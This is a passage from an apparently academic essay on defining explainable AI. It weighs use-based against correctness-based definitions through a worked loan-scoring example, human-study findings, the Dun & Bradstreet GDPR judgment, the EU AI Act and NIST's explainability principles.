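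A loan officer who wants to know whether the applicant will repay may still prefer the false explanation. Missed payments are probably better evidence about repayment than a postcode, and pointing them out could improve the officer's decision. Under a use-based definition that takes this decision as its task, the model counts as explainable even though the letter hides how it works. A placebo comparison would rule out random highlights but not this letter, because the officer does use the information in it.

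### Choosing a task that deception fails

A defender of use-based definitions can reply that this is the wrong task. If people want explanations so that they can check a model, the definition should require that explanations let them do so. For example, it could require that people catch more of the model's errors with the explanation than without it. Random highlights that only make people follow the model more often would not meet that definition.

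This test is demanding for correct explanations too. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that people could tell to some extent when an AI was right, but that adding an explanation didn't significantly change this ability. In Lai and Tan's study, people shown random highlights followed right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones (p = 0.015), while the difference wasn't significant for people shown real heatmaps. This doesn't mean that random highlights expose errors better, because people can notice some errors by reading the review, and the test didn't compare the two groups with each other.

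An explanation can also help people detect errors without being correct. A program could highlight sensible words when the model is confident and silly ones when it isn't, without checking which words the model used. If the model's confidence is a good guide to when it is right, readers would learn to distrust verdicts with silly highlights and would catch more errors, even if every highlight were false about the model. Such a program could also meet Jin and colleagues' condition for beating the AI, which concerns only how often people accept right and wrong answers. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming from the start that explanations are truthful enough.

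Another option is to ask about the model directly. Guo and colleagues describe an audit in which an auditor judges whether a language model learned from toxic comments. The auditor sees text the model produced, along with descriptions of the internal features that were most active. Giving the auditor one description didn't change its accuracy, while giving it five raised accuracy by 0.04. The auditor was a language model, so this isn't evidence about people. A wrong description could still help in this audit, though a made-up one probably wouldn't. If an auditor reads that a feature responds to swearing when it really responds to insults, the mistake won't matter much as long as both are signs of toxic training data.

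What-if questions are harder to answer correctly with a false explanation. The original lender subtracts 3 points for each missed payment. Suppose each missed payment also leads to exactly one late fee, and the lender tells an applicant with 3 of each, "We would have approved you with 1 late fee, but not with 2." This explanation is false because the model doesn't use fees. But an applicant who relies on it will predict the lender's decisions perfectly as long as fees and missed payments go together. The applicant will discover the mistake only after persuading the bank to refund 2 of the fees, applying again, and being rejected again.

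A test that included refunded fees would catch this. The more changes to the inputs a test covers, the fewer false explanations can pass it. If readers had to predict the model's output for every possible input, an explanation that let them always predict correctly would have to match the model's behaviour completely. Correctness would then follow from the definition even though the definition never mentions it. The explanation would still only have to be correct about what the model does, not how it does it, because two programs can give the same output for every input and work differently inside.

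So a useful explanation may still need to be correct, but how correct depends on the task. An explanation can help someone judge whether an applicant will repay without being correct about the model at all. It can help someone catch the model's errors as long as something about it varies with whether the model is right. To help someone answer what-if questions, it must be right about how the model behaves in the cases those questions cover.

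A critic could say that someone who chooses the last of these tasks has already decided that explanations must be true and has picked a test to match. The critic is partly right, but the defender has an independent reason for the choice. The applicant wanted a loan and wasted months getting fees refunded because the explanation was false. On this view, an explanation's truth about the model matters because people act on it. The defender can also run the test without a separate measure of faithfulness, by changing the inputs and comparing the model's new outputs with people's predictions.

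Any real test covers a limited number of cases. A lender that knew the questions in advance could write letters that answered them correctly but misled applicants about everything else. Applicants could then pass the test, and the lender could call its system explainable. Anyone who defines explainability by such a test would have to keep adding questions or explicitly require the explanation to be correct.

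## Whose use counts, and for what purpose

A use-based definition has to specify the readers as well as the task. A data scientist who knows the lender's averages and the form of its rule can make good use of the attributions −2 and −6, while the rejected applicant can make very little use of them. The same two numbers may therefore make the lender's system explainable to the data scientist but not to the applicant. One could object that explainability then depends on facts unrelated to the AI. If a hospital taught its patients statistics, for instance, its diagnostic model could become explainable to them without any change to the model.

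### Readable to whom

Many ordinary words work the same way. A Finnish newspaper is readable to people who know Finnish, and it becomes readable to a foreigner who learns the language, without the newspaper changing. Readability is still a matter of fact, because anyone can check whether a particular person can read the paper. When nobody mentions the readers, people usually infer them from context. If someone in Helsinki calls a newspaper readable, they presumably mean that adults in Finland can read it.

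The training course is therefore a weak objection. If patients who take it can answer questions about their diagnosis that they couldn't answer before, the hospital has made its model more explainable to them, though training may be a poor way to do it. A radiologist who will read thousands of attributions can reasonably spend a week learning to read them. A patient will probably see only one, so it makes more sense to change the explanation than to train the patient.

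Property-based definitions also depend partly on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how closely an explanation's steps match the steps inside a neural network doesn't depend on who reads it. But they also think the best explanation does depend on the reader, because readers start with different concepts and have different goals. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to monitor it. So even people who think correctness is the same for everyone may need to specify a reader before judging which correct explanation is best.

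Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, limit the relativity in another way. They define explainability as the potential of information to be used for explaining, as distinct from the explanation that a particular person receives. The lender could turn the same information into a technical report for its engineers and a plain letter for applicants. On this view, the system may be explainable to everybody, provided that somebody is willing to write an explanation for each audience. This distinction is sensible, but it does little to help an applicant who has received only the raw scores.

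### Choosing an easy audience

An explanation can be usable for one group but not another, which becomes a problem when someone tests it on one group and then makes a claim about the other. In the same way, a doctor's ability to read her own prescription doesn't show that the pharmacist can read it.

Suh and colleagues found that many of the papers that tested explanations on people had recruited college students. They question such tests when the explanations are meant for cybersecurity experts, pilots or doctors. Many papers also didn't disclose the participants' expertise, education or relationship to the researchers, so readers can't tell how easy an audience they were. Researchers may not be choosing an easy audience deliberately, since students are cheap to recruit, but a test on students still doesn't show a hospital whether its doctors can use the explanations.

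An explanation's usefulness depends on working conditions as well as expertise. One commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post about an explainable AI talk had studied how acute-care clinicians use decision-support algorithms. The commenter had yet to meet a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure, and said that people tended to stop using such tools after a month or two. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that explanations could seem more useful to doctors who aren't rushed.

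Even when an explanation is tested on the right audience, a high average success rate can hide a group that can't use it. Suppose 900 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are comfortable with arithmetic, and 80% of them can use its letter to work out what would have led to approval. Only 10% of the other 100 can. The overall success rate is 73%, although the letter is nearly useless to the smaller group.

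Defining explainability relative to particular users and purposes is mostly harmless if a claim of explainability names the readers, the task and the conditions, and if these match the situation in which people will rely on the explanation. A hospital buying a diagnostic model can insist on evidence from tests with doctors like its own. Rejected loan applicants can't make such demands of a lender, so a regulator or some other outsider would have to choose the test for them.

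### Scientific discovery

Suh and colleagues exempt some scientific work from their demand for tests with people. In this work, scientists explain a model to learn about the thing it models, such as a disease, and then publish the principle they find, which other specialists can check.

The scientists who found the principle have already used the explanation, so the exemption need not be a concession to property-based definitions. Sometimes other people can use the explanation too. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schut and colleagues, who found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. Grandmasters were able to learn from these concepts.

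However, when specialists check a principle, they are not checking the explanation that suggested it. In the blood pressure example, a researcher might propose from the faithful score of −10 for age that ageing protects people from the disease, and a study of patients would refute this. An unfaithful explanation could also suggest a principle that turns out to be true. A confirmed discovery shows that an explanation helped once, but it is weaker evidence that the same method will help again. To find out whether the method generally helps scientists, somebody would have to count its failed suggestions too, and compare all its suggestions with those scientists come up with on their own.

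### Model development

Explanations that help engineers improve a model may have only a handful of readers. A definition can specify those engineers as the intended users, but an experiment with three of them provides little evidence about engineers in general.

Developers have the advantage of being able to measure the result on the model itself. Guo and colleagues describe debugging as a decision problem in which the developer chooses a repaired model, and the payoff is how accurately that model performs on new data. If the repaired model makes fewer errors, the developers have succeeded, no matter what they thought of the explanation or how confident they felt.

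It is harder to show that people succeeded because of an explanation than to show that they succeeded. Orgad and colleagues report that Agia and colleagues identified harmful examples in a robot's training data, then matched or beat the best existing results with only 33% of the original data. To credit the explanations for this, we would want to know how well the robot did with a random third of the data, or with a third that an engineer had chosen in some simpler way. Orgad and colleagues recommend such comparisons and complain that researchers often compare explanation methods only with each other. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than methods based on the models' internal workings.

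### When the reader is an AI system

Developers can also have an AI system read the explanations, as Guo and colleagues did in their audit for toxic training data. They prompted a language model, Qwen3-14B, to act as a security analyst and answer yes or no. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions of the audited model's internal features, from examples of text that activated each one.

A perfect reasoner would have gained almost nothing from a fourth or fifth description, because the first three contained nearly all the useful information. Qwen3-14B's accuracy had risen by only 0.02 with three descriptions and kept rising with the fourth and fifth, so it evidently wasn't making full use of the first three. Guo and colleagues suggest training the model to use the descriptions better as one remedy.

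The paper presents Qwen3-14B's answers as simulated human decisions. They are weak evidence about people because nobody compared them with human answers on the same task. A model may also interpret descriptions it wrote itself more easily than a person would. But if a developer plans to use Qwen3-14B as the auditor, the model is the intended reader, and the same results are direct evidence that it can use the explanations.

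A use-based definition could accept AI systems as readers, but "explainable" would then be a much less interesting label. A capable enough AI system might answer many questions from the full record of a neural network's calculations. Almost every model would be explainable to such a reader, including models that no human understands. People who ask for explainable AI presumably want more than this.

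It seems better to ask what a person can do at the end of the process. Suppose a rejected applicant gives the lender's letter to an AI assistant and asks whether 2 missed payments would have been few enough for approval. If the letter contains the scoring rule, the assistant can do the arithmetic, and even an applicant who can't multiply by 3 gets a correct answer. This counts as human use, much as reading a foreign newspaper with a translator does. If the letter contains only the scores −2 and −6, the assistant can't answer, because lenders with different rules could have sent the same scores.

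The case is different if the AI reader passes on only a verdict. A manager who hears that an AI auditor has approved a model can act on that, but has no more of an explanation than before. The manager still has to decide whether to trust the auditor, which may be just as opaque as the model. This may not matter if the purpose is to fix faults, because the developer can test the repaired model. But if the purpose is for people to oversee AI, they have to do some of the understanding themselves, though an AI reader can help.

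### Actionable interpretability

Orgad and colleagues propose a research standard that puts use ahead of understanding. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings about a model help people take actions that serve a purpose beyond interpretability. By actions they mean decisions that people would not have made without the findings. Examples include a developer removing bad training data and a doctor overriding a diagnosis. Predicting the model's output in an experiment wouldn't count by itself, because it serves no purpose outside the study of explanations.

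They treat actionability as a matter of degree, with two dimensions:

- **Concreteness** is how precisely the research describes an action. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions for changing a model score high.
- **Validation** is how much evidence there is that the action is useful. An untested idea scores low, and a systematic test of real outcomes scores high.

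A paper can specify who should use an explanation and for what purpose, but not validate that use. For example, a lender's paper might say exactly how loan officers should use attributions to overrule the model, without testing whether officers who do this make better decisions. The argument for testing with people is mostly about validation, but a vague claim is hard to validate. Nobody could design an experiment to check whether an explanation "promotes transparency" without first deciding who should be able to do what with it.

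The requirement that people would not have made the decision without the explanation excludes some real uses. A doctor may read an explanation, find that it confirms a diagnosis, and carry on as planned. The doctor has used the explanation, and would have acted differently if it had looked wrong, but it changed no decision in this case. The standard works better across many cases, since an explanation that is useful for checking diagnoses should change some of them.

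Orgad and colleagues also discuss objections, including one from the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. They say they don't disagree. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, but they don't ask every paper to be immediately useful, and call exploratory work "imperative to drive the field forward". One of their examples is a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues that described parts of a language model as a kind of memory, without recommending any action. Later researchers built on it to develop methods for editing what a model has learned.

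Some researchers think interpretability research should aim only at safety, and worry that its insights will also make AI more powerful. Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that includes performance as well. Others doubt that interpretability can compete with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence, and that the successful examples they cite are a relatively small fraction of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

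Their patience with exploratory work is compatible with a strict use-based definition of "explainable". Geva and colleagues could publish a finding about a model's memory without claiming that the model was now explainable to its users. The standard for a good research paper can be looser than for a claim about a product, because a hospital or lender may act on the product claim immediately.

### Contesting a decision

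Guo and colleagues measure an explanation's behavioural value by whether people decide better with it. This may be the wrong test when the reader is not making the decision. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether the lender made a mistake, and to object if it did.

Suppose 2 of the applicant's 3 missed payments are errors in the lender's records. The correct score is then 8 − 3 = 5, so the lender should have approved the loan. The attribution of −6 for missed payments is helpful here because it directs the applicant to the right part of the file. It doesn't show whether correcting the record would change the decision, but the applicant can ask the lender to run the calculation again. So an attribution can be good enough for contesting a decision even if the applicant can't use it to answer what-if questions.

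Researchers could test letters for this purpose by giving volunteers mock files, some of which contain an error, and asking whether they would object. The percentages below are invented:

| What the letter says | Objected when the file had an error | Objected when the file was correct |
|---|---|---|
| "We have rejected your application" | 30% | 30% |
| "We have rejected your application. We sometimes make mistakes" | 60% | 60% |
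| "We have rejected your application, mainly because you missed 3 payments" | 60% | 15% |

The warning in the second letter doubles the number of justified objections, but only because it makes everyone object more. The third letter helps people tell a wrong decision from a right one. A lender that counted only objections would miss this difference, and a lender that counted only complaints about its service might prefer the first letter.

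People may also be owed an explanation when they have nothing to contest. A judge who sentences a defendant gives reasons, and most people would think this right even if the sentence is correct and no appeal is possible. The reasons could have no behavioural value, since they may not improve any of the defendant's decisions. They seem to matter because the court, by giving them, treats the defendant as someone who can understand and judge them, and not just as a case to process.

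A use-based definition can include this purpose if it counts understanding the reasons as a use. Testers could ask people to say in their own words why they were turned down and whether they think the decision was fair. But such tests can't fully establish whether the lender treated applicants with respect. A comforting falsehood would be disrespectful even if it left applicants feeling well treated. And if an applicant throws away a clear letter unread, the lender has probably still met its obligation, which is to provide an explanation the applicant could use.

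### Cooperative and adversarial settings

In a talk discussed in Hullman's blog post, the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative from adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, the person who supplies the explanation and the person who reads it both want it to be accurate, as a hospital's engineers and doctors usually do. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. For example, a company that has refused someone a loan may be reluctant to reveal the real reason, because applicants could use it to make small changes and get a different answer.

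Von Luxburg argued that there is little point in trying to guarantee good explanations in the adversarial case. Methods such as SHAP and LIME can give very different explanations of the same prediction, and small changes to the model can alter them. A company can therefore choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition and still hides what matters. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), which von Luxburg wrote with three colleagues, adds that there is enough ambiguity for the company to produce explanations that nobody can contest, even without designing them to defeat a particular method.

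The lender could exploit this by changing the group with which it compares the applicant. The scores −2 and −6 come from a comparison with the average applicant. Suppose the lender uses its existing customers instead, and they average an income of 7 and 2 missed payments:

- income: 2 × (4 − 7) = −6
- missed payments: −3 × (3 − 2) = −3

Income now looks like the main reason for the rejection. Each pair of scores is correct for its own comparison, but an applicant who receives the second pair is less likely to look for errors in the payment record.

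This is a serious problem for property-based definitions because the company can usually find some explanation with the required properties. It is also a problem for use-based definitions if the company chooses the readers and the task. The test with mock files would be harder to cheat if a regulator ran it and didn't tell the lender which files contained errors. Letters that drew attention away from the payment record would then do badly, even if their scores were faithful.

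Von Luxburg was only slightly more hopeful about cooperative settings. She discussed an extension of Shapley values that also scores combinations of inputs. The description it gives of a model is exact if it includes combinations as large as any the model uses. But 30 inputs form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion combinations in total. The guarantee is most useful for simple models, which people least need explained. Even when two parties have the same interests, the explanation may be either incomplete or too long to read.

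### A credit score in court

According to Hullman's report of the talk, laws guaranteeing a right to explanation miss the point about adversarial settings. A recent European case shows how such a law deals with an uncooperative company. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and it supplied a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

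The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Vienna court asked what this means, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The Court began by comparing translations of the law. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", and the Romanian uses one for "relevant". The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has a certain value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary rather than choosing between them.

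It then held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them express their view of the decision and contest it. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A company can't meet this standard just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

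This excludes the full record of a neural network's calculations, which would be the best explanation under a definition that required only correctness. It may not exclude a formula as simple as the lender's, since the Court objected to complexity, not mathematics. The Court also said that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. "We would have approved you with 1 missed payment, but not with 2" is one such statement.

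It is less clear whether feature attributions meet the Court's standard. The Court said that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A plain sentence listing income and missed payments would be enough for that, and the two scores with a short introduction might be too. An attribution could perhaps satisfy this part of the judgment even if it didn't help the applicant answer any what-if question. But the applicant could argue for more, because the Court emphasized contesting decisions.

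According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision". One particular person must therefore be able to use the explanation, but the judgment doesn't require anyone to test explanations on people. If there is a dispute, a judge or an authority decides whether the company has met the requirement, and a judge may be a much more skilled reader than the customer.

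Dun & Bradstreet Austria had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the protected information to an authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore catch a false explanation even if the customer can't. This review is less effective against an explanation that is true but selective. The lender could truthfully say that an income of 6.5 would have led to approval, and leave out that 1 missed payment would have done so too.

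### The AI Act and the NIST principles

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions that protect different readers. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Sovrano and colleagues, who analysed the 2021 draft, called this kind of explainability "user-empowering". But the deployer of a credit-scoring system is the lender, so an explanation could satisfy Article 13 without any applicant seeing it.

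Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere (*Article 86, EU AI Act*). *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the article also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. A loan officer's involvement would therefore not remove an applicant's right. But the deployer has to explain only the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which could be less than a full account of how the model reached its score.

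The two articles apply from different dates because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the group of rules that includes Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the earlier date would apply to our lender.

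Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The amended timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list it among the exceptions. Its effect before December 2027 is less clear, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

Neither article requires a test with readers. "Enable" in Article 13 means that use must be possible, and "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 could mean an intelligible form or something a little stronger. In practice, much will depend on technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late arrival of these standards as one reason for the amendments. A standard could require experiments with deployers or only a formal score.

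Sovrano and colleagues want the measures in such standards to suit the needs of different readers, which is a reason to consider how people use explanations. They also want reproducible results, and warn that subjective evaluations may not provide them. This concern is fair for ratings, but less so for tests with right answers, such as whether a loan officer spots an error in a file.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312) in 2021. Its "Meaningful" principle calls for explanations that a system's intended recipients can understand. NIST accepts that different groups may need different explanations, and it covers accuracy in a separate principle. A system meets the "Meaningful" principle only if the recipients do understand, which is closer to a use-based definition than anything in the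 two European laws. But the principles are voluntary guidance, so a developer who calls its explanations "meaningful" doesn't have to show NIST that anyone understood them.

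## Definitions that require both correctness and use

An explanation that is correct about the model may not be useful to the person who receives it, and vice versa, so the obvious remedy is to require both. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that a faithful explanation misleads people just as much as an unfaithful one if they misinterpret it. Several authors have turned the requirement into a definition or a test, but they disagree about whether it defines an explanation, a good explanation or an explainable system.

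### Kim's grasp-ability test

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) imagines a kindergartner who asks a medical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him the latest scientific paper on the subject. The paper is correct, but the boy can't understand it, and Kim sees no point in explainable AI that leaves its users in the same position. Caring only about the effect on users is also dangerous, because if the aim were just to make oncologists trust an AI's diagnoses, a "hypnotizing explanation" might work very well.

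Under the grasp-ability test, an explanation is good to the extent that its audience can understand that x happened because of y. The audience understands this to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. The audience can answer relevant what-if questions.
2. The statements or pictures in the explanation are reasonably accurate, meaning that they correspond to the AI's internal workings.
3. The audience's success with the questions isn't luck.

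The what-if condition is there because people can repeat an explanation without grasping it, like the person in Páez's example who knows that greenhouse gases warm the earth but not how. Kim uses a similar example and would test for understanding by asking what would have happened if the gases had not increased. Sullivan (2018) reports considerable agreement among epistemologists that being able to answer questions is part of understanding why something is so.

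The accuracy condition rules out the hypnotizing explanation. To rule out lucky answers, Kim suggests asking several questions, or variations of one, and checking whether the answers are consistently right.

### Six questions for the loan applicant

The rejected loan applicant has an income of 4 (in tens of thousands) and 3 missed payments. The lender's rule is 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, and it approves at 4. A tester could ask the applicant what the decision would have been in these six cases:

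| Income | Missed payments | Score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | rejected |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | approved |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | rejected |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | approved |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | approved |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | rejected |

Someone who tosses a coin for each answer gets 3 of the 6 right on average, and all 6 right one time in 64. The next table gives the results for four possible letters, assuming the applicant can do arithmetic and guesses whenever the letter doesn't determine the answer. As in the earlier example, each missed payment leads to exactly one late fee, but the model doesn't use fees.

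| What the letter says | Accurate? | Answers the letter settles | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions of −2 and −6, average of 7, approval mark of 4 | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| "We would have approved you with 1 missed payment, but not with 2" | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| "We would have approved you with 1 late fee, but not with 2" | No | 2 | 4 |
| The scoring rule and the approval mark | Yes | 6 | 6 |

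The applicant who receives the attributions does no better than chance. The letters about missed payments and late fees score the same, so on these questions only the accuracy condition distinguishes the true letter from the false one.

A reader can predict correctly by luck without guessing at random. Suppose an applicant who has read only the attributions assumes that 10,000 of income matters exactly as much as one missed payment, and that an improvement of two steps is enough for approval. This theory is wrong and nothing in the letter supports it, but it gives the right answer in 5 cases out of 6, failing only for an income of 6 with 3 missed payments. Some people in the 2026 correctness experiment may have relied on a wrong theory in this way, since they predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern.

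Asking more questions will expose the coin-tosser, but exposing the applicant with the wrong theory takes questions on which the theory's prediction differs from the lender's decision. One is an income of 7 with 4 missed payments, where the theory predicts approval but the real score is only 2. Another is an income of 2 with no missed payments, where the theory predicts rejection but the lender would approve.

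### How accurate, which questions and what pass mark

Kim doesn't say how accurate "reasonably accurate" is, only that not everything in the explanation has to be strictly true. Suppose the lender writes, "We approve people with an income of at least 5 and no more than 2 missed payments." The lender does approve everyone who meets this rule, but it also approves some people who don't. If those people are rare, the rule might correctly predict 95% of the lender's decisions, which sounds reasonable. But it would be wrong about our applicant's case. The applicant would conclude that getting down to 1 missed payment is pointless without a higher income, when it would have been enough for approval.

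A regulator who wanted to apply the accuracy condition would also have to choose a test of faithfulness before choosing a threshold. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers' tests differ substantially in what they require, so one explanation can pass one test and fail another.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring faithfulness through prediction. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a similar question. A faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate. This nearly merges Kim's first two conditions into one. But the false letter about late fees would pass this test if late fees and missed payments also occurred together in the similar cases, so there is still a reason to check the explanation's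 accuracy separately.

Comparing people who have seen the explanation with people who haven't improves on Kim's test, as one of Kim's own examples shows. A black mortgage applicant accuses a bank of racial discrimination. The bank submits ten equally qualified fake applications, and its AI accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from black applicants. The bank then explains that the AI had learned to associate African American names with poor postcodes, and poverty with repayment. To test this explanation, Kim would ask the applicant what would have happened with a name that sounded more white. But the applicant had already accused the bank of discrimination, so would presumably have given the right answer before hearing any explanation. Someone guessing between the two possible answers would also be right half the time.

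Kim's other example has a different fault. An AI explains that it classified a bird as a cardinal rather than a scarlet tanager because the bird didn't have black wings. The reader must say what would have happened if the wings had been black. Kim accepts "less likely to be a cardinal" but not "more likely to be a Scarlet Tanager", although both seem right, so a reader who understood the explanation perfectly could be marked wrong.

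These are only illustrations, and a careful tester could fix both, but they show that a lot depends on who writes the questions. Kim requires only that the questions be relevant to the context. If the lender could choose them, it might ask only about missed payments at an income of 4, and its letter about missed payments would then get full marks.

Kim leaves the pass mark to regulators, who could set a minimum for each domain. Kim compares this to the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, which scientists find useful even though it is only a convention. A conventional pass mark can screen out most people who are guessing. If a test had 20 two-choice questions and a pass mark of 15, only about 2% of guessers would pass. But a regulator can't use the convention to decide whether 15 out of 20 is good enough, because that depends on the consequences of the mistakes, and a robot that works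 near people should hardly have the same pass mark as a film recommender.

The regulator would also have to decide whether the mark applies to each reader or to the average. If half the readers answer all 20 questions correctly and the other half get 10, the average is 15 even though half the readers have learned nothing.

### A good explanation or any explanation

Kim words the grasp-ability test as a test for *good* explanations, so something can fail it and still be an explanation. For example, the paper on Down's syndrome is a correct explanation but was a bad one to give a small boy. Someone who agrees with Hempel about what an explanation is could therefore accept the test as Kim words it. Leue and colleagues similarly require an explanation to be both correct and understandable before they call it "good".

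Kim isn't entirely consistent about this, and elsewhere describes the proposal as defining explanation through understanding. The more modest version seems better because it lets us say that −2 and −6 are an explanation of the applicant's score and that the lender should have sent a different explanation.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines a model as explainable if there exists an explanation that is accurate to the model, is in language the audience can understand, and meets its purpose. The lender's model qualifies because the scoring rule is such an explanation. It would qualify even if the lender kept the rule secret and sent every applicant a pair of attribution scores. This is a sensible meaning for "explainable", but a regulator who wants applicants to benefit would also have to require the lender to send them the explanation.

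### Testing the content and the presentation separately

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, keep correctness and use apart and test each in its own way. They want two things from an explanation:

- Its content is correct about the model. Researchers can mostly check this with algorithms.
- Its presentation is effective for the intended readers in their actual setting. Researchers have to check this with people.

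They say that an effective but incorrect explanation can be dangerous, while a correct but ineffective one is a wasted effort. They compare their approach to software testing, in which engineers test each component alone, then in combination, then as part of the whole program, and finally ask whether the program meets its users' needs. The lender could check that its program calculates −2 and −6 correctly, and separately check that applicants can read the chart in its letter. If applicants then drew the wrong conclusions, the lender would have a better idea of what to fix. Without separate tests, it might redesign the chart when the program had actually swapped the scores.

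The letter can fail even if the scores are right and every applicant reads the chart perfectly, because nobody can learn from the chart what would have led to approval. Sokol and Vogt also want tests of the complete system, and only such a test would catch this problem.

Like Freiesleben and König, Sokol and Vogt would let a new algorithm skip user studies if it produces a well-established type of explanation, such as statements about what would have changed the decision. But they also warn that results from user studies don't necessarily transfer to other settings, so using the same type of explanation isn't enough.

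### Understanding with background knowledge

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". This definition has roughly four conditions:

- The system provides transparent insights into how it works.
- The insights fit the reader's background knowledge.
- The reader, or whoever is explaining, reasons about them.
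- The reader comes to understand as a result.

Their example is a decision tree, a kind of flowchart that sorts cases by checking one input at a time. A small tree is explainable to anyone who knows how to follow it and what the inputs mean. As the tree grows, many readers can no longer reason through it, even though every branch is still visible. A program can help by doing some of the reasoning, for instance by searching the tree for a similar case with a different outcome. On this definition, a full record of a neural network's calculations isn't enough, but it could be used to produce an explanation that is.

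Sokol and Flach allow an explanation to be less truthful if this doesn't harm understanding, and like Páez they give the example of an underground map. They therefore face the same question as Kim about how much inaccuracy is too much.

Sokol and Flach are stricter about use. They don't count passing an exam by memorising the answers as understanding. They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. They conclude that experiments should measure more than whether people complete a task.

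An applicant who mechanically follows the lender's scoring rule could answer every what-if question correctly and get a perfect score on Kim's test. There seems to be nothing else about the model for the applicant to understand, because the model is just that rule. Why the lender subtracts 3 points for a missed payment rather than 2 is a question about the lender. With a complicated model, correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding, since a reader might memorize a few without learning anything that applies to new cases. Asking new questions would reveal this, and Kim proposes the same method for detecting lucky answers.

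### Choosing a means to an end

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) argues that the choice of explanation method should depend on the topic (what needs explaining), the stakeholder (who needs the explanation) and the goal (what the explanation is for). Once these are fixed, people should adopt a method if and only if it furthers the resulting end.

This is more than a checklist of properties. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed that developers publish a standard description of each method, including its intended audience and the background knowledge they need. Buchholz finds this detailed and useful but says it doesn't connect methods to particular situations. For example, a loan applicant with no expertise shouldn't get a detailed account of the system's internal processes, but one interested in machine learning might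 ask for it.

The goal matters because an explanation can be correct and understood without serving it. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that an income of 7 would have been enough. The applicant takes a better job in another city and reaches an income of 7, but misses a fourth payment because of the cost of moving. The new score is 14 − 12 = 2, and the lender rejects the application again. The explanation was correct about the model and the applicant understood it, but it left out how a change in income might affect everything else. Buchholz describes a similar criticism of such explanations and concludes that they can be suitable for contesting a decision but unsuitable for planning how to get a better one.

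Buchholz has no separate condition for correctness and uses "explanation" for whatever an explainable-AI technique produces. If the goal is to judge hotel reviews better, random highlights help, so following the rule seems to mean using them. Buchholz could answer that people must reach the goal through an explanation of the topic, and random highlights explain nothing about the model. This is a good answer, but it relies on an account of what it takes to explain something, which Buchholz deliberately leaves open.

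### Explaining and interpreting

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give the two conditions to two different words:

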